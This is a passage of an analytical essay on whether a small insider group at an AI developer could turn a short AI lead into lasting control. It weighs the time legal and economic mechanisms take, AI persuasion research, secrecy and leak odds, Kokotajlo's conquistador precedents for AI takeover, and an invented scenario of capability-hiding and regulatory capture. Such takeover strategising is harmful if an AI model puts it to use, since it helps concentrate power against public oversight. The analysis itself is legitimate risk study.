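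| Founders' special votes | A few months, around a share sale | 6 months | Yes | The founders themselves, or lenders if money runs out |
| Emergency law | 3 to 13 days to pass | 3 months, given a crisis | Until repeal or expiry | The legislature, a court |
| Ordinary law | 1 year to more than 4 | 12 months at best | Until repeal | The legislature, a court |
| Treaty | 3 months to 21 years | Usually none | Yes | Members, by leaving or amending it |
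| Technical standard | 4 months for the first big rival, about a year for wide use | 6 to 12 months | Yes, but with little control | Users who copy and change it |
| Large government contract | 15 months to choose a supplier | None | Often for some months | The customer, a court |
| Data centre | 1 to 5.5 years, or 4 months in an existing factory | 6 months with a building, otherwise 12 at best | Yes, but its chips age | Lenders, a landlord, a government |
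| Chip plant | 19 months to 6.5 years | None | Yes | A government, or toolmakers who stop supplying it |

Most of the fast cases involved somebody who couldn't wait. Bear Stearns was about to collapse, and Congress feared a depression. An AI leader with an ordinary product to sell should expect timelines closer to the slow end of each range.

### What AI labour could speed up

A very capable AI system could still shorten many of these times. How much depends on which steps it can do.

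| Mechanism | AI could shorten | AI could not shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Winning customers | Sales work, connecting software, moving data | The customer's decision |
| Standards | Drafting, writing and testing software | Rivals' agreement to adopt them |
| Scarce assets | Finding and valuing them, drafting contracts | The owner's consent, legal waiting periods |
| Regulation | Drafting, predicting objections, lobbying material | Votes, court hearings |
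| Offices and vetoes | Planning and preparing negotiations | Consent from those who would lose power |
| AI inside institutions | Adapting the system, testing it, training staff | Permission to use it for sensitive work |
| Buildings | Design, permit applications, scheduling | Construction, delivery of equipment |

Suppose AI can do a share *a* of a project's work *s* times as fast, and the steps must be done one after another. The project then takes (1 − *a*) + *a*/*s* of its original time. If AI does 40 percent of a twelve-month project ten times as fast, the project takes 7.7 months. Even if AI did that part instantly, the project would take 7.2 months. To finish within six months, the group would have to give AI at least half of the work, however fast the AI was.

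When AI speeds up part of a job, work can pile up at the first step that still needs a person, as software companies have already found. In 2025 Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams, compared data from more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily completed almost twice as many code changes as the others, but reviewing each change took 91 percent longer, and Faros found no clear improvement for companies as a whole. These teams may have differed in other ways, and AI can now do more of the reviewing.

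Drug development has the same problem on a longer timescale. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a target for a lung disease and a drug to act on it in about 18 months. It had its candidate by February 2021 but did not publish the results of a small trial in patients until June 2025. An insider group that invented a drug in a week would still have to wait to see whether patients got better.

### Could AI persuade people to agree faster?

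Many of the steps in the right-hand column depend on consent, so AI that was extremely persuasive might shorten those too.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with about 77,000 people in Britain. Among people who initially disagreed, one conversation with the most persuasive setup shifted opinions by about 26 points on a 100-point scale. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers asked some participants again a month later, roughly two-fifths of the persuasive effect remained.

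People are harder to persuade when they already have a firm opinion. In an experiment before the 2024 American election, Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters only about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Both studies used models that are now outdated, and newer ones are probably more persuasive.

Neither study asked anyone to give up something valuable. A company director deciding whether to give the founders permanent control has lawyers, a few days to think and possibly their own AI adviser. The director could also check the claims they hear, which would help if the most persuasive system is also the least accurate.

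A small persuasive effect could still decide a close vote. Suppose a proposal needs five votes from a committee of nine, and each member independently has a 40 percent chance of agreeing. The proposal passes 27 percent of the time. If persuasion raises each member's chance to 50 percent, it passes half the time. But if persuasion raises each member's chance from 10 to 20 percent, the proposal's chance of passing goes from about 0.1 percent to 2 percent. AI persuasion would therefore help an insider group most with people who were already close to agreeing.

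### What using a capability gives away

An insider group can keep a capability secret most easily by not using it. Releasing it publicly can help others copy it, even if the developer withholds some details. When OpenAI released o1 on 12 September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. But it also published a graph showing that the model did better when it had more computing power to think with. According to Forethought's Tom Davidson, that graph helped others copy o1.

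The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks later and released R1, which anyone could download, in January 2025. DeepSeek may already have been working on it, so the announcement may not fully explain how quickly the model appeared. Still, a researcher who knows that something works, and roughly why, can stop working on the alternatives.

Rumours reached the public ten months before the announcement. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a discovery called Q\*, and the following July it reported that OpenAI was continuing the project under the name Strawberry. OpenAI's insiders had a long head start, but outsiders knew during those ten months that there was something to look for.

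Some uses of an AI system reveal less about its capabilities than others. If a company buys a grid connection, its rivals learn little, because they already knew it wanted electricity. If it sells a system, they can test it and train their own models on its answers. If it launched a cyberattack that no human could have designed, its rivals and every intelligence agency would learn that a new capability existed. An insider group can therefore use its system more easily to search and plan than to coerce anyone.

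### Colleagues and governments

The group also depends on colleagues outside it. Suppose 20 people know what the group is doing, and each has a 2 percent chance of disclosing it in any month. The chance that nobody discloses it in six months is 0.98¹²⁰, or about 9 percent. With five people, it is 55 percent. The 2 percent is a guess, and the calculation treats each person's decision as independent, though real colleagues influence each other. Still, keeping the group small clearly helps. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, who would add to the number of people who might notice.

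Colleagues can refuse to cooperate as well as disclose the plan. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's work on Maven, a military AI project, and around a dozen resigned. Within weeks, Google decided not to renew its contract. Other companies took over the work, so the protest affected Google more than the Pentagon. But an insider group would fail if it lost its own company's cooperation. The group could replace some colleagues with AI, but whoever ran the computers might still notice how much computing power the group was using.

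The company would own most of what the group obtained, so directors or a court could take it away even if the secret held.

The government could act faster than any of them. In April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the American steel industry, hours before a strike was due to begin. The Supreme Court ruled on 2 June, about eight weeks later, that he had no power to do this. If a government seized an AI developer's computers and a court reversed the seizure just as quickly, the developer would still have lost almost a third of a six-month lead.

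### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

Conquest can be faster than purchase or legislation. Daniel Kokotajlo made the strongest historical case for this in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. In each case he describes, a small European force with somewhat better technology defeated much larger opponents. He was asking whether an AI system could take over the world without being vastly more capable than everyone else, but the cases are also relevant to a few people with better AI.

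Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. By November he was holding the Aztec emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlan, and ruling through him. This lasted until mid-1520, when the city rebelled, the emperor died and the Spaniards fled with heavy losses. Cortés returned with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, and took the city in August 1521. He had first gained control within seven months of landing, but lasting control took 28 months and an army that was only about 1 percent Spanish.

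Francisco Pizarro, with 168 soldiers, captured the Inca emperor at their first meeting in November 1532. He entered the capital, Cuzco, a year later. But Spain governed through puppet rulers, and one of them, Manco Inca, escaped and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements. Kokotajlo dates full Spanish dominance to 1572, forty years after the emperor's capture.

Afonso de Albuquerque wanted to control trade in the Indian Ocean for Portugal by seizing a few ports. He took Goa in early 1510, lost it within a few months and retook it that November. In 1511 he captured Malacca, on the route to China, with 1,500 Portuguese and 800 auxiliaries. His attack on Aden, at the entrance to the Red Sea, failed in March 1513, and he secured Hormuz, at the entrance to the Persian Gulf, only in 1515. Kokotajlo's claim that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513 is therefore too generous.

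Goa is nonetheless one of the best examples of a position that outlasted a lead. The Dutch overtook Portugal at sea in the seventeenth century and captured Malacca in 1641, but Portugal held Goa until India took it in 1961. Albuquerque's limited aims probably helped. *The First World Empire*, a Resenha Crítica review of a book on Portugal's wars, says that whatever military advantage the Portuguese had in western India did not let them control large territories there.

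Kokotajlo attributes these conquests to better technology and to better strategy and diplomacy, which the Europeans had learned from earlier expeditions. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes a takeover as a process of persuading people to obey you. Each victory brings new allies for the next battle, so the conqueror never has to be stronger than everyone at once.

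Matthew Barnett and others replied that disease mattered more than Kokotajlo had acknowledged. Smallpox ravaged Tenochtitlan before it fell. It had probably also killed the previous Inca emperor, whose death set off the civil war that Pizarro found. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might require a period of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three history books. His best evidence is Albuquerque, who succeeded without an epidemic, although he captured ports rather than empires.

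The disagreement is partly about what an epidemic does to a state. If it killed nine-tenths of the Incas, the survivors would still vastly outnumber 168 Spaniards. But an empire that has just lost its ruler, his heir and many of its commanders may be unable to unite the survivors, in which case comparing headcounts makes the conquest look more surprising than it was.

Historians also give the allies much more credit. Matthew Restall argues that native allies so outnumbered the Spaniards that the conquest was in many respects a civil war, according to Publishers Weekly's review of his *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*. ICT reports that he attributes the conquest to disease, local rivalries and Spanish steel, and rejects superior cunning, which is half of Kokotajlo's explanation. *Myths of military revolution* goes further, treating European military innovations as insignificant before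 the Industrial Revolution. It argues that Europeans succeeded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to the powerful states they met in Asia and Africa.

The Times Higher Education reviewer in *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* thinks Restall is on weaker ground when he plays down the weapons. According to BookPage's review of Camilla Townsend's history *Fifth Sun*, the Aztecs were smart and effective but couldn't overcome horses, steel and guns.

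If Cortés's allies were essential, he won quickly because he used armies that already existed and had their own reasons to fight. An AI developer's insiders would need similar allies, perhaps a faction in a government or an army, and those allies would also have their own plans. Cortés's enemies couldn't learn to make steel weapons in two years, whereas rivals in AI have usually caught up within months.

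Cortés was also far from anyone who could arrest him. His expedition was illegal, and the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his to stop it. But by then Cortés had been in Mexico for a year, and he defeated the force and recruited the survivors. An AI executive's government can send someone to make an arrest within hours.

### A hypothetical six months

In this invented scenario, eight people at an American AI developer, four of them founders, have an unreleased system that they expect rivals to match in six months.

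In the first month, the group uses the system to look for undervalued assets and finds a bankrupt aluminium smelter with a large grid connection. The board approves buying an option on the site because the price is low and nobody has to explain how the group found it.

In month 2, the company raises money. Because its recent results are excellent, investors accept new shares that give the four founders a permanent majority of the votes. The other four members of the group get ordinary shares and begin to question the company's purpose.

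In month three, criminals shut down several hundred hospitals with a cyberattack. The group's system finds the flaw they used and repairs it in two days. The government accepts the company's offer of free protection for 90 days. But rival developers now know what AI can do, so they move staff onto the same problem and will catch up in month five.

In month 4, Congress writes an emergency law on hospital security. The group has a clause ready that would require suppliers to complete a year of supervised testing first, but exempt systems already in use. Only the company would qualify immediately. Its rivals also have good AI and use it to find the clause the same day. Then an engineer tells a Senate committee that the company had this system for three months before the attack and warned nobody about the flaw.

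The sequence would most likely stop here. The earlier steps needed agreement from people who benefited and had little reason to ask questions. The clause needs votes from politicians who can hear from competitors, and by then the group has had to show what its system can do. Congress passes the law without the clause and requires hospitals to have at least two approved suppliers.

In months 5 and 6, two rivals release systems about as good as the company's. The government keeps the company as one of three suppliers. The company still has its option on the smelter, and the founders still have their votes.

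If the clause had passed, no rival could have sold to the hospitals for another year. The company's market would have been protected until month 16, long enough to get an ordinary law passed or finish a data centre at the smelter. One early position can give a group time to secure slower ones, so the group would have had good reason to put most of its effort into the clause.
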